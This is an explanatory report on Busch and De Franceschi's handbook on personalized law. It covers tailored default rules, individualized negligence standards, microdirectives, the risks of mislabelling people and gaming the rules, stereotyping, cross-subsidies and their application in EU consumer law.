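# Busch and De Franceschi's Handbook "Algorithmic Regulation and Personalized Law" (2021)

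## What is the handbook, and what problem does it address?

Busch and De Franceschi's *Algorithmic Regulation and Personalized Law* (2021) is a handbook of legal scholarship on whether data and artificial intelligence should be used to tailor legal rules to individuals. Most rules today are the same for everyone. A speed limit applies equally to a beginner and a rally driver, and when someone dies without a will, the statute divides the estate among the surviving relatives by fixed fractions, regardless of the dead person's characteristics. Personalized law is law that varies what it requires of people, or how it protects them, according to individual characteristics inferred from data. The book's introduction and fourteen chapters discuss how such law might work, mainly in contract, consumer and tort law (the law of liability for harm), and what might be wrong with it.

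Both editors are law professors. According to the book's author notes, Christoph Busch taught at the University of Osnabrück in Germany and was a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project. Alberto De Franceschi was an associate professor of private law and intellectual property at the University of Ferrara in Italy. They co-chaired the Digital Law Group of the European Law Institute, an association that works on developing European law.

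C.H. Beck, Nomos and Hart (an imprint of Bloomsbury) published the book jointly. The Beck edition came out on 2 December 2020, the Nomos edition on 7 December and the Hart edition on 24 December. The printed publication year is 2021, and the online edition is dated 2022, so citations to the same book can differ by two years. It has 292 pages (Nomos lists 306, presumably counting the front matter). The title changed late, as a 2020 notice of Busch's own chapter still lists the volume as "Data Economy and Algorithmic Regulation: A Handbook on Personalized Law".

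The handbook brings together two groups of scholars, both of whom Busch thanks in the acknowledgements to *Implementing Personalized Law* (2019), his essay on consumer and privacy notices. The first group is De Franceschi and the participants in a March 2017 conference on "granular legal norms" at Villa Vigoni, a German-Italian centre on Lake Como. The second is the participants in a University of Chicago Law Review symposium in April 2018. The symposium's organisers, Omri Ben-Shahar, Anthony Casey, Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz, all wrote for the first part of the handbook.

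### Who wrote what

| Part | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Ariel Porat, Lior Strahilevitz | Tailored default rules and disclosures |
| | Omri Ben-Shahar, Ariel Porat | Tailored standards of care in negligence |
| | Anthony Casey, Anthony Niblett | Computed instructions in place of rules and standards |
| 2. Critique and theory | Hans Christoph Grigoleit, Philip Maximilian Bender | Generality and particularity in law |
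| | Marietta Auer | Granular norms and the concept of law |
| | Pasquale Femia | Legal types and information |
| | Francesco Denozza, Marisaria Maugeri | Transfers between people whom a rule treats alike |
| 3. Contract, consumer and tort law | Pietro Sirena | Financial services |
| | Hans-W. Micklitz | Big data and the types in consumer law |
| | Francesco Paolo Patti | Unfair terms in consumer contracts |
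| | Christian von Bar | Tort law |
| 4. Technology and behaviour | Philipp Hacker | Behavioural sciences |
| | Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich | Smart contracts and non-discrimination |
| | Christoph Busch | Enforcement |

The three chapters of Part 1, by five scholars from the United States, Israel and Canada, fill pages 5 to 114, well over a third of the book. All three share their titles with articles that the same authors published in American law reviews between 2014 and 2017, so the proposals were in print years before the handbook. The other thirteen authors are Europeans, and they wrote most of the critique and nearly all the application to particular fields of European law. They had less room. Auer's *Granular Norms and the Concept of Law* (2021) takes eighteen pages and von Bar's chapter on tort law takes five, while the opening three chapters average more than thirty-five. The split between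 American proposals and European doubts is not clean, though, because Busch and Hacker had both published their own proposals for tailoring European law.

*Personalization and Granularity of Legal Norms in the Data Economy: A Transatlantic Debate* (2021) is the editors' four-page introduction to the handbook. Its abstract describes how big data analytics and AI could "recalibrate the relationship between law and individuality" and change the basic structures of legal systems. The publisher's summary of the handbook is more concrete and describes rules that lawmakers could fit to specific individuals. According to the summary, the handbook covers both the advantages and the dangers of "legal micro-targeting", including its effects on privacy and the protection of general interests. The introduction has little room for a theory of these changes, and the editors had already set theirs out elsewhere.

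### Why law deals in types

Busch and De Franceschi make their own argument in *Granular legal norms: big data and the personalisation of private law* (2018), a chapter in a research handbook on data science and law. They revised the chapter for that book's second edition as *Granular legal norms: Towards data-driven personalization of private law?* (2024). The abstracts of the two versions outline the argument, and Busch's 2019 essay sets it out step by step.

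The handbook starts with the problem of typification, which means legislating for a standard type instead of for each individual. EU consumer law, for instance, uses an "average consumer", whom the European Court of Justice describes as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Few shoppers match that description exactly, so a notice written for the average consumer tells some buyers what they already know and confuses others. Busch compares a type to an approximate value in mathematics. It is close enough for most purposes but produces errors at the edges, where a rule covers people it shouldn't or misses people it should cover.

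Busch draws on the economic analysis of law to explain why the law puts up with these errors. Every exception, and every exception to an exception, makes a rule harder for the legislator to design, for businesses and consumers to understand and obey, and for courts to apply. Adding distinctions reduces errors but increases these "complexity costs", so a sensible legislator stops when the complexity costs of another distinction would exceed the harm from the errors it would prevent. Where that point lies depends on how much information people can handle, which is why the editors call the use of types "a concession to the imperfections of a legal system administered by humans".

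If that is right, the best rule becomes more detailed once machines do the processing, because distinctions that were too much work to draw become easy. The editors call the result a granular legal norm, meaning a rule tailored to much finer differences between people or situations than ordinary rules recognise. Existing law already separates children from adults and consumers from traders, but a granular norm would divide these groups much further than a human drafter would.

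The editors also conclude, in the 2024 abstract, that granular norms "could increase individual fairness without reducing legal certainty", two values that usually conflict. Legal certainty means that people can know in advance what the law requires of them, and individual fairness means that the outcome suits the particular person and case. Finer distinctions used to make the law fairer but less certain, because it is hard to predict how a rule full of exceptions will apply or how a judge with wide discretion will decide. A computer, however, can apply a rule with a thousand distinctions as consistently as a rule with two.

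Consistency is only part of certainty, however. A person who cannot work out a rule with a thousand variables can be certain of her position only if somebody tells her, before she acts, how the rule applies to her. The editors' conclusion therefore depends on a way to tell people the result as well as a working algorithm. It also depends on types being mainly a response to scarce information, which Busch says they "essentially" are. Insofar as types serve other purposes, cheaper computing is no reason to abandon them.

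To support the case, Busch compares standardized notices to Henry Ford's offer of a car in any colour so long as it was black. He points out that since the 1990s manufacturers have moved to mass customization, in which each buyer configures the product. The comparison illustrates the change, but I would not rely on it as an argument, because car buyers choose their own colour, whereas a personalized rule may assign people to a category they did not choose.

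Between 2018 and 2024, the argument stayed much the same, but the wording became more careful. The 2018 abstract says that personalized law might replace impersonal law, while the 2024 abstract refers to readjusting a balance, and its title ends in a question mark. "Data analytics and AI" also replaced "Big Data". This follows a wider change in vocabulary, which *Introduction to the Research Handbook in Data Science and Law* (Mak, Tjong Tjin Tai and Berlee, 2024) attributes to the fascination with generative AI.

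### The example of inheritance

The three examples in the 2024 abstract are mandatory disclosures, negligence and inheritance. Inheritance is the easiest to follow, and its best-known version comes from Porat and Strahilevitz's *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), the article on which the handbook's first chapter is based. Intestacy law distributes the property of people who leave no will. It is a set of default rules, which means it applies only where the person has not arranged something else. One natural aim for such rules is to distribute the property as the dead person would have wanted.

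Fixed fractions match people's wishes poorly because people want different things. Horton recounts in *Personalized Intestacy?* (2020) that Porat and Strahilevitz cite studies in which married fathers are more likely than married mothers to leave everything to their spouse. A statute that varied with the sex of the deceased would therefore come closer, on average, to what people want. Porat and Strahilevitz would also consider job, wealth, health, length of marriage and the children's ages, and they imagine a probate court using an algorithm to divide an estate based on the deceased's purchases.

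This example illustrates the editors' trade-off. A judge could in principle inquire into what each person would have wanted. That might be fairer than fixed fractions, but the heirs would not know their shares until the case ended, and the person best able to testify would be dead. An algorithm is supposed to give the individual answer without the inquiry.

Horton reviews a 2019 article on big data and the family by Shelly Kreiczer-Levy, who sees one attraction in personalized intestacy law. Present law favours the nuclear family, and a tailored rule could provide for a lover, a close friend or a child whom the deceased raised but never adopted. But she doubts that data about the deceased alone would reveal enough, since bequests reflect relationships. A record of purchases, for example, may not show which child someone favoured. She also repeats an objection that others had made to personalized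 law in general, that opaque rules create uncertainty of their own. This objection challenges the editors' claim about certainty, because heirs who cannot reconstruct how the program reached their shares may be no better able to plan than if they were waiting for a judge.

Busch and De Franceschi name privacy and the principle of equality as limits in both versions of the chapter, and the inheritance case raises both concerns. The probate algorithm has to process a lifetime of spending data. In an essay, Busch asks whether personalized law would merely replace the old conflict between certainty and fairness with a new one between fairness and privacy.

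Personalization also raises a problem of equality. A statute based on the finding about fathers and mothers would give widows more than widowers because of their sex. The average may be accurate, but a widower whose wife would have left him everything would still lose out. The statute would treat him as a "husband" rather than a "spouse", and even this narrower category would not describe his marriage. More data would narrow the category further, but it would not settle which differences between people the law may act on, which is not a question about information costs.

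### How personalized law relates to algorithmic regulation

The term "algorithmic regulation" in the handbook's title comes from a separate literature. Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation: A critical interrogation*, uses it for decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continually collecting data from the setting they regulate, computing knowledge from it and adjusting their operation towards a goal fixed in advance. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation: A maturing concept*, define it more briefly as sustained, intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. It differs from the regulation *of* algorithms, such as the EU's rules on AI, in which the algorithm is controlled rather than used as a means of control.

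Yeung sorts these systems into eight forms, based on two options at each of three stages. The standard of behaviour can be fixed or adaptive. Monitoring can rely on historic data or on predictions from inferred data. At the last stage, the system can execute its decision automatically or only recommend something to a person.

Busch describes one kind of personalized law, tailored consumer notices, as "a form of algorithmic regulation", and his version fits Yeung's definition well. Software uses data about each buyer to select what to tell them, gathers feedback on whether the notice helped, and revises it. In Yeung's scheme, the standard is adaptive because what the seller must disclose changes with the data. The data may be historic, such as past purchases, or may include predictions about what the buyer needs to know. The last stage is closer to recommendation than to automatic execution,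 since the buyer still decides.

Algorithmic regulation and personalized law overlap, but each can exist without the other. A legislature could use a single survey to set different intestacy shares for husbands and wives. That would be a crude form of personalized law, but not algorithmic regulation, because there would be no continuous flow of data and hardly any behaviour to steer. Conversely, Ulbricht and Yeung count COVID-19 contact-tracing apps as algorithmic regulation, but an app can tell people they have been near an infected person without imposing different legal duties on different people.

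## How would rules tailored to each person work?

Part 1 of the handbook proposes tailoring contract terms, the duty to take care, and legal instructions in general. The chapters are behind a paywall, so the details here come from earlier articles with the same titles. In the chapters on defaults and negligence, the headings match those of the earlier articles almost one for one.

### Default rules

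Under the most influential theory, a default rule should copy the term that most parties would have agreed on, so that only the minority has to write something else into the contract. Lawyers call this a majoritarian default. An example is section 2-308 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for sales law in nearly every US state. Under that section, the buyer collects the goods from the seller's place of business unless the parties agree otherwise.

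Porat and Strahilevitz ask whether the rule that buyers collect their goods suits Dan, who uses a wheelchair and has bought a large television. Collecting it would probably cost him more than delivery would cost the shop, so both sides would prefer delivery at some price. A separate default for wheelchair users would provide for delivery without any negotiation. The shop could charge for the service, and either side could still opt out. Karavas and Salihu (2025) report in *The Legal Subject in the Society of Singularities* that the handbook chapter keeps this example. The chapter also keeps the argument that a badly fitting default raises the cost of contracting and may, in the worst case, prevent a deal.

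Some defaults instead give one party a term it dislikes. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named these penalty defaults in 1989. Their example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case under which the victim of a broken contract recovers only the losses the other side could foresee. A customer with unusually large losses at stake therefore has reason to mention them before signing, and the other side can then raise the price or take more care.

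Porat and Strahilevitz expect such rules to matter less as firms learn more about their customers, but they see a use for a default that suits only a minority. For example, a shop that sells medical equipment might deliver to the home by default, even if most of its customers could collect their orders. Those who can collect can easily say so and ask for a discount, whereas someone with a hidden disability may not want to explain it at the counter.

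Most preferences are harder to observe than the use of a wheelchair, so the article proposes a form of sampling. A public agency or an industry body would pay a million Americans to study contract terms carefully and choose among them. A program would compare each of the other 314 million residents with these "guinea pigs", using purchases, personality, demographic data and other behaviour. Each resident would get by default the terms chosen by the guinea pigs most like them. Later changes in the guinea pigs' choices would not affect a contract already signed, and customers could ask to see the terms before buying. Firms or agencies would do the matching, because judges have no experience of profiling.

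Porat and Strahilevitz think personality explains much of why someone's shopping would reveal which contract terms they want. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Porat and Strahilevitz cite a model that used Facebook activity to predict 33% of the variation in extraversion, 26% in neuroticism and 17% in conscientiousness.

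The personality score must then also predict the person's preference, and the article's own evidence for this is weak. Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler surveyed about 340 people and found no significant relationship between organ donation and any Big Five trait. Social conservatism did better, but it explained only 9% of the variation in who was a donor, and the article concedes that this is probably too little to justify different defaults. The guinea-pig method could work without the personality theory. It requires only that people who look alike in the data want the same terms, an empirical assumption that may hold for some terms and not others.

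### A standard of care for one person

A customer can contract out of a default they dislike, but a driver can't contract out of the duty to take care around strangers. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by taking too little care, and it usually measures care against what a "reasonable person" would have done. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to make allowances for a man of limited intelligence who had caused a fire. The court said a standard based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

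Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, want courts to replace the reasonable person with the "reasonable you", a standard based on what the court knows about the particular defendant. Courts already do this to some extent, expecting less of children and more of doctors, but not very consistently. For example, a Maryland court declined to expect more of a professional racing driver.

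The article distinguishes two ways people differ. Skill is how cheaply someone can reduce a danger, and riskiness is how much danger remains at a given level of care. In its example, an accident costs the victim $100. For the average person, low care costs $6 and leaves a 22% chance of an accident, medium care costs $16 and leaves a 10% chance, and high care costs $26 and leaves a 2% chance. Skilled people pay 50% less than average for the same care, and unskilled people pay 50% more. At each level of care, the chance of an accident is 50% lower than average for safe people and 50% higher for risky people. The table adds the cost of care to the expected harm.

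| Level of care | Average | Skilled | Unskilled | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $28 | $25 | $31 | $17 | $39 |
| Medium | $26 | $18 | $34 | $21 | $31 |
| High | $28 | $15 | $41 | $27 | $29 |

If the law must set one level of care for everybody, medium care is best, at an average cost of $26. With personal standards, skilled people and risky people take high care, while unskilled people and safe people take low care. The average cost then falls to $23, whether people differ in skill or in riskiness, assuming equal numbers of each type.

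A new driver is often both unskilled, which calls for less care, and risky, which calls for more. Ben-Shahar and Porat say that these two results can apply to different precautions. A driver who cannot work a complicated safety device need not install it, but she should drive more slowly to compensate. If only one precaution is available, the stronger effect determines whether she should take more or less of it.

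The $3 saving assumes that everyone obeys the uniform standard, an assumption the article later relaxes. Suppose careless people have to pay only for the additional harm their carelessness caused. An unskilled person would then ignore the medium standard, because low care costs $9 plus $12 in expected damages, which is less than the $24 cost of medium care. Safe people would ignore it too. Since people already depart from a standard that is too strict for them, tailoring improves the care only of those who face one that is too lenient. On the article's figures, the uniform standard would then cost $24.50 on average where people differ in skill and $24 where they differ in riskiness, so tailoring would save only $1.50 or $1, respectively.

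Tailoring rules by skill also discourages people from improving. Someone who trains and becomes skilled lowers the total cost of her activity from $31 to $15, but her own spending on care rises from $9 to $13, so she would do better to stay unskilled. Tailoring by riskiness rewards improvement. In this example the reward is too large, because a risky person who becomes safe saves $20 on care while society gains only $12.

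Tailoring by skill and tailoring by riskiness also differ in how they affect how much people drive or do other dangerous things. People who meet the standard do not pay for the harm that remains, so they have too little reason to do less of these things. Tailoring by skill raises this unpaid harm from $10 to $22 for the unskilled and lowers it from $10 to $2 for the skilled, which makes the problem worse overall. Tailoring by riskiness raises it from $5 to $11 for safe people but lowers it from $15 to $3 for risky ones.

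For these reasons, Ben-Shahar and Porat find riskiness easier to defend as a basis for tailoring. They also describe a hybrid where a personal standard can be stricter than the uniform one but never more lenient. This looks like the best version of the proposal because, if people correct overly strict standards themselves, the hybrid reaches the same $23 as full tailoring and the victims of unskilled drivers get some compensation.

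The article also considers whether personal standards would be just. Corrective justice is the idea that tort law puts right a wrong between two people. On one account of it, the injurer's costs should not affect how much safety the victim can demand, so an unskilled driver has no claim to a lower standard. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the cost of avoiding it. If a precaution became ten times cheaper, victims could fairly expect more of it. That is a good reason to ask more of skilled people but a weaker one to ask less of unskilled people, and Ben-Shahar and Porat fall back on the case for raising standards.

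Tailoring by riskiness again causes less difficulty. Under the uniform standard, a victim faces a 5% chance of an accident with a safe driver and 15% with a risky one. Personal standards narrow the gap, changing these chances to 11% and 3%. But they move the drivers' burdens apart, from $16 each on care to $6 for the safe driver and $26 for the risky one. Tailoring by skill brings burdens closer together, from $8 and $24 to $13 and $9.

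### What if the labels are wrong?

All these figures assume that the court knows which type of person it is dealing with. The following example, created for this report with different numbers, tests how much depends on that assumption.

Suppose a level of care *x* costs a driver *x*. The expected harm is 100/*x* for a safe driver and 400/*x* for a risky one. The safe driver's total cost, *x* + 100/*x*, is lowest at *x* = 10, where it is 20. The risky driver's total cost, *x* + 400/*x*, is lowest at *x* = 20, where it is 40. Personal standards therefore cost 60 in total. A single standard *s* for both drivers costs 2*s* + 500/*s*, which is lowest at *s* ≈ 15.8, where it is about 63.2.

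If the law swaps the two personal standards by mistake, the safe driver takes too much care, at a cost of 25, and the risky driver takes too little, at a cost of 50. The total of 75 is 15 more than under correct tailoring, which saves only about 3.2 compared with the single standard. If each label has the same chance of being wrong and the law applies the labels as given, tailoring costs more than the single standard once more than about 22% of the labels are wrong.

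A lawmaker who knew the error rate could do better by moving the two standards closer together. With 22% errors, the best standards would be about 12.9 for drivers labelled safe and 18.3 for those labelled risky, at a total cost of about 62.3. So if someone has measured the error rate, poor data are a reason to tailor the standards less, but not necessarily to stop tailoring them.

Larger differences between people do not make errors more tolerable. If the risky driver's expected harm were 900/*x*, correct tailoring would save more, with a cost of 80 compared with 89.4 under a uniform rule. But each mistake would also cost far more, and tailoring would do worse than the uniform rule once the error rate passed about 18%.

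### Instructions before the act

Courts apply even a tailored negligence standard only after the accident, so drivers have to predict what it will require. Ben-Shahar and Porat think that people could predict a personal standard more easily than the present one, since they know themselves better than they know the average driver. This is plausible for eyesight, but less so for reaction time, which few drivers have ever measured.

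A rule such as "50 km/h" tells drivers in advance what they must do, while a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" leaves a judge to decide that afterwards. Choosing between them involves the trade-off between certainty and fairness that the editors describe. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the article behind their handbook chapter, that a new form of law, the microdirective, will replace both. Drivers would then not have to guess what the law requires.

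Under a microdirective on driving speed, the legislature sets a general goal. A program uses data about the driver, the road and the weather to predict how different speeds would serve that goal. It then selects a speed and sends it to the dashboard in time for the driver to obey. The driver sees one number, however complicated the calculation. Casey and Niblett regard traffic signals as an early form of this. A yield sign leaves the decision to the driver, a stop sign always requires the driver to stop, and a light with sensors changes with the traffic.

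Specifying the goal is harder than supplying the data. As Casey and Niblett point out, a program that aimed only to minimise accidents would set the speed limit at zero. Lawmakers would have to say how much delay, fuel use and pollution they would accept for a given reduction in injuries. They can avoid saying this when they post a sign reading "55". In some fields they may be unable to agree on a goal. A legislator who wants prison sentences to deter crime needs a different program from one who wants them to give offenders what they deserve.

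As a shortcut in some of these cases, Casey and Niblett suggest training the program on past judgments to predict what a judge would have decided. This would make outcomes more consistent, but it would also preserve any bias the judges shared. Because fewer disputes would reach court, the program would also have little new material to learn from.

### How people would respond

According to Casey and Niblett, microdirectives would have the benefits of rules and standards "without the costs of either". In *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) quote this claim and argue that it overlooks how people react. They imagine a health system that measures everyone's condition perfectly and treats the sickest first. Bob, who has a bad liver, drinks a bottle of champagne to make it worse and moves up the transplant queue. Everyone else in the queue is worse off, and Bob needs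 more care than before. A cruder first-come, first-served rule would have given him no reason to drink.

A tailored rule works as designed only if nobody can gain by changing their behaviour in response, a condition economists call incentive compatibility. People might give false information, disguise their characteristics or, like Bob, actually become worse. The driver in the negligence example who avoids training is a milder case of the same thing.

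Risky drivers in the two-driver illustration would also have a reason to pose as safe. A risky driver who passes as safe saves 10 in care, so she would spend up to 10 on the disguise. No safe driver wants to look risky, so disguise would only lead the law to mistake risky drivers for safe ones. If the law treated every driver labelled safe as safe, tailoring would do worse than the single standard once about a third of risky drivers passed as safe, even before counting what they spent on disguise.

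Porat and Strahilevitz saw part of this problem. They describe a Canadian credit-card company which found that people who bought felt pads for their chair legs were exceptionally good at repaying debts. Once the finding was public, anyone could buy felt pads before applying for a mortgage. Porat and Strahilevitz still consider the problem manageable for default rules, because firms keep most of their methods secret, pretending takes effort and is hard to keep up, and a false profile brings unsuitable terms in other contracts. They add that asking for a different term would usually be easier than pretending.

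That last reply fails for a speed limit or a duty of care, and Porat and Strahilevitz concede that gaming would be a much larger problem if people could not opt out. Secrecy is also harder to defend in law than in credit scoring. Barry and colleagues point out that democratic oversight requires some transparency, which helps people manipulate the rules. The guinea-pig proposal has the same problem because it would let people see and correct their profiles.

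None of this shows how many people would bother. Barry and colleagues mention that Uber customers can check a fare and then decline the ride to seem like bargain hunters, but the size of the effect would vary with the stakes. They still expect personalized law to be useful, and perhaps a major improvement.

### Stereotypes

A rule can also mislabel people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Porat and Strahilevitz accept that a default based on one trait, such as sex, is imprecise and may be morally problematic. They prefer to combine many traits, and they think the right to opt out may ease the concern about stereotyping. But the other traits may still reveal the sensitive one. The article cites researchers who predicted people's race from their online behaviour, and it warns that an unexplained correlation may rest on grounds the law prohibits.

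People cannot opt out of a personalized negligence standard. Ben-Shahar and Porat imagine a 65-year-old who hits a child while driving at 35 miles per hour. That speed might be reasonable for the average driver, but if older drivers react more slowly, it might be negligent for him. Yet their footnotes cite research in which drivers over sixty made up for distraction by driving more slowly. A standard based on age alone could account for older drivers' slower reactions without accounting for their caution.

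The proposed rule would also depend on the man's own driving record, which should help. Until that record is long enough, though, he would be judged by other people's reflexes. In the two-driver illustration, errors fell at random, but errors of this kind would fall repeatedly on the same group. They could be unfair even if they were rare enough for tailoring to save money. Whether they are compatible with equality before the law is a separate question.

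### Who pays for whom

Even if the labels were accurate, a tailored rule could make some people pay for a right that only others have. Rules that treat everyone alike already often make people who cost little pay for people who cost a lot, which economists call a cross-subsidy. Porat and Strahilevitz discuss two customers, Dana and Jim, who buy the same television at the same price. Dana researches her purchases and almost never returns anything, while Jim buys on impulse and often changes his mind. If a tailored rule gave only Jim the right to return goods, because he needs it more, Dana would pay for his returns through the price.

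They reply that the present law may already do this. If everyone has a right to return goods, the price covers the average cost of returns, so Dana subsidises Jim. If the law tailored both the right and the price, each would pay for their own returns. If it tailored only the right, they think Dana should probably have it and Jim should not, since he returns so much only because others bear the cost. Jim would then subsidise Dana, but by less than she subsidises him now.

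The reply is economically sound, but it changes the default's purpose. A tailored default was at first supposed to give people the term they wanted. Jim wants the right to return goods, but he loses it because he would not pay its full cost.

Francesco Denozza and Marisaria Maugeri end their chapter of *Algorithmic Regulation and Personalized Law* with a section headed "What's wrong, if anything, with cross-subsidy?" Dan's television shows why the question matters. If the law made home delivery the default for everyone, all customers would share the cost through the price. Under the tailored default, the shop can charge Dan for delivery, so he pays more because he uses a wheelchair. Many people would want Jim to bear the cost of his impulsiveness, but not Dan to bear the cost of his disability. A program that predicts what each customer will cost the shop cannot make that distinction unless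 lawmakers first decide which costs people should share.

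## How could European consumer law use and enforce tailored rules?

EU law treats anyone who hires a builder for private purposes as a consumer. That includes someone who has just bought a country mansion for €2 million, can dictate the terms of its renovation and could easily absorb the cost of bad work. It also includes someone who reads with difficulty and knows little about consumer rights. *Should Data Shape Private Law?* (Busch, Goanta and colleagues, 2022) uses the mansion buyer as an example of someone who has little need of the protection consumer law gives. It adds that the "average consumer" in EU law is a poor model for people who are less literate or less aware of their rights.

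The mansion buyer gets too much protection because the definition of a consumer ignores wealth and bargaining power, while the other buyer gets too little because a notice can satisfy the law if an average reader would understand it. EU law recognises "vulnerable consumers", whom the directive on unfair commercial practices identifies by traits such as age, infirmity or credulity. Busch and colleagues think this category only partly solves the problem.

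### Duties that depend on the customer

EU law already requires financial firms to consider the individual customer. An investment adviser, for example, must ask about a client's experience, finances and tolerance for losses before recommending a product. In *Algorithmic Regulation and Personalized Law*, Pietro Sirena discusses such "know-your-customer" rules for investment, insurance and credit under the heading "the personalization of financial services". The adviser's duty to ask is the same for every client and only the recommendation varies, whereas a tailored rule could vary the duty too.

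A German law of 2016 comes closer to this by requiring banks to offer advice to customers who have used more than 75% of their agreed overdraft for at least six months. Only customers whose accounts show signs of trouble receive the offer, so Busch calls it a crude example of a personalized financial warning. He suggests that psychology could refine it. In research he cites, extraverted people on low incomes spent more on status goods than introverted ones. A bank might therefore offer extraverted customers on low incomes advice earlier, at 60% of the limit or after three months. It could infer their extraversion from their bank accounts or from Facebook or Instagram.

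The refinement looks weaker than the original rule. Months of heavy borrowing are direct evidence of the problem the advice addresses, whereas extraversion only makes that problem more likely. A lower threshold for everyone would also trigger the advice earlier. It would produce more unnecessary offers, but banks would not have to study customers' Instagram accounts.

### Measuring how people make decisions

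Philipp Hacker's chapter discusses what he calls the "knowledge problem" in behavioural law and economics. Psychologists have found many biases in how people decide, such as undue optimism, but lawmakers do not know who has a particular bias or how strongly. Protecting the most biased people may burden everyone else, while relying on people's good judgment exposes those who lack it. Hacker considers whether psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, could supply this information, so that disclosures, default rules and mandatory rules could vary with the results.

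Hacker (2017), in *Personalizing EU private law*, had already proposed a framework of this kind. His examples include clearer or simpler disclosures, default caps on overdraft charges, and usury laws, which limit the interest a lender may charge. In another of his examples, cited in Busch's essay, a seller would have to highlight the deadline for withdrawing from a purchase if a shopper's history shows that she often returns goods too late. Highlighting it by mistake would do little harm, since she could ignore the message, but a mistaken interest cap could prevent someone from getting a loan, and that person could not opt out of the cap.

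In the handbook, Hacker lists two limits on tailored rules, the strength of empirical correlations and algorithmic bias. An illustration that is not his shows why the first matters. Suppose a lawmaker wants to protect the more impulsive half of the population and identifies them by a test score. If the score explains 33% of the variation in impulsiveness, it puts about 31% of people in the wrong half, assuming the two follow a bivariate normal distribution. The Facebook model of extraversion that Porat and Strahilevitz cite predicts equally well. In the two-driver example, however, tailoring stopped being worthwhile at an error rate of about 22%, and to reach that rate the score would have to explain about 59% of the variation. Other rules will have other thresholds. A lawmaker could also act only on extreme scores, where mistakes are rarer, but the rule would then miss many of the people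 it should protect.

Even an accurate score may not show whom a rule would help. Busch and colleagues describe Eva Ascarza's research on companies that try to keep customers from leaving. These companies usually target the customers most likely to leave, but Ascarza found that they should target those most likely to respond to an offer, because the same offer can have no effect on some customers and drive others away. Similarly, the shopper most likely to miss a deadline may be the most likely to ignore a warning about it. Lawmakers would need to test the warnings in experiments as well as predict how shoppers will behave.

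Hacker's safeguards include oversight, audits of the algorithms, and privacy protections. In the 2017 article he also proposes pseudonymization, which replaces a person's name with a code, and a "legal blockchain" to store and update each person's parameters. These measures could hide a shopper's identity from whoever calculates her score, but a seller who has to act on the result would still learn it. For example, a seller who must show her a warning for impulsive buyers learns that she is probably impulsive, and could use this against her.

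Hacker argues that tailoring would ultimately serve equality before the law, because it would base legal distinctions on measured differences rather than on a status such as "consumer". Zeno-Zencovich (2021), in *"Smart Contracts", "Granular Norms" and Non-Discrimination*, is more worried about equality. According to the abstract, granular norms are already common in advanced markets but increasingly raise concerns about discrimination, especially in consumer goods and services. The chapter includes a section on creditworthiness. A credit score may predict repayment accurately and still lead to worse terms for an ethnic group whose members have lower incomes. Zeno-Zencovich also objects to calling the automated performance of a contract a "smart contract", and argues that such contracts are "smart" only for the side with the informational advantage.

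### Unfair terms and new types of consumer

Tailored default rules would also affect the control of unfair contract terms. Under a 1993 directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith. Patti (2020), in *Personalized Unfair Terms Control*, explains that national default rules provide a benchmark for judging the term and fill the gap if a court removes it.

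If the defaults varied by consumer, the benchmark would too. For example, Porat and Strahilevitz would make home delivery the default for Dan, a wheelchair user. A standard term requiring every buyer to collect the goods would depart from Dan's default but match his neighbour's, so a court might replace the term with home delivery for Dan alone.

Patti's handbook chapter, *Personalization of the law and unfair terms in consumer contracts* (2021), evaluates theories of personalized law for standard consumer contracts in light of EU law. He calls his approach "futuristic" and considers whether it could lead to an amendment of the directive. He also looks for ways to minimise cross-subsidies and tackle discriminatory pricing, and for a new enforcement technology that would also cover smart contracts. Some new form of enforcement would be necessary. A consumer association can now challenge a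 standard term on behalf of everyone, but with personal benchmarks it might have to show for whom the term was unfair.

Tailored rules can still rely on types of consumer, however. Hans-W. Micklitz's chapter, *De- or Re-typification through Big Data Analytics?*, ends with a part headed "Big Data Analytics and Re-typification". Data might replace "the consumer" with individuals, or it might sort people into new types. Busch's plan for privacy notices would do the second, with a program rather than a legislature defining the types by clustering users according to their past behaviour.

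It matters who draws the categories that tailored rules rely on. Busch and colleagues, citing an earlier report by Micklitz, ask whether individualised law would lose the "social oil" that the protection of consumers and workers brought into private law. People who know that they belong to a legal category can organise, as consumers and tenants have done, but people grouped by an algorithm would not know that they had anything in common.

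### Busch's three uses

Busch's closing chapter, *Algorithmic Regulation and (Im)Perfect Enforcement in the Personalized Economy*, connects the decline of types to a wider social change. The sociologist Andreas Reckwitz has written of a "crisis of the general". In Busch and colleagues' summary of the idea, which cites the chapter, institutions used to see a person as a representative of a group, such as citizens or consumers. With enough data, they can see a unique individual "defined by a cloud of data points".

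In the chapter's abstract, Busch (2020) lists three uses for personalized law: tailoring disclosures on digital marketplaces, reducing discrimination in the sharing economy and improving traffic flow in smart cities.

His 2019 essay gives several examples of tailored disclosures. EU law requires online sellers to tell buyers which systems their software works with. The usual notice names an operating system and version number, which is useless to someone who doesn't know what her computer runs. A shop that can detect the computer could tell her that the program will work on it. A card company selling travel insurance could use a customer's spending record. If she regularly travels to Iraq or Libya, the company would have to display prominently that the policy excludes those countries.

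Busch's most controversial example is based on the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from their purchases and sent them advertising. The law could require a retailer that knows a customer is pregnant to warn her when she buys alcohol or raw cheese. Busch admits that this may seem "a little bit creepy" and does not recommend it, but he thinks lawmakers now have to decide where to draw the line.

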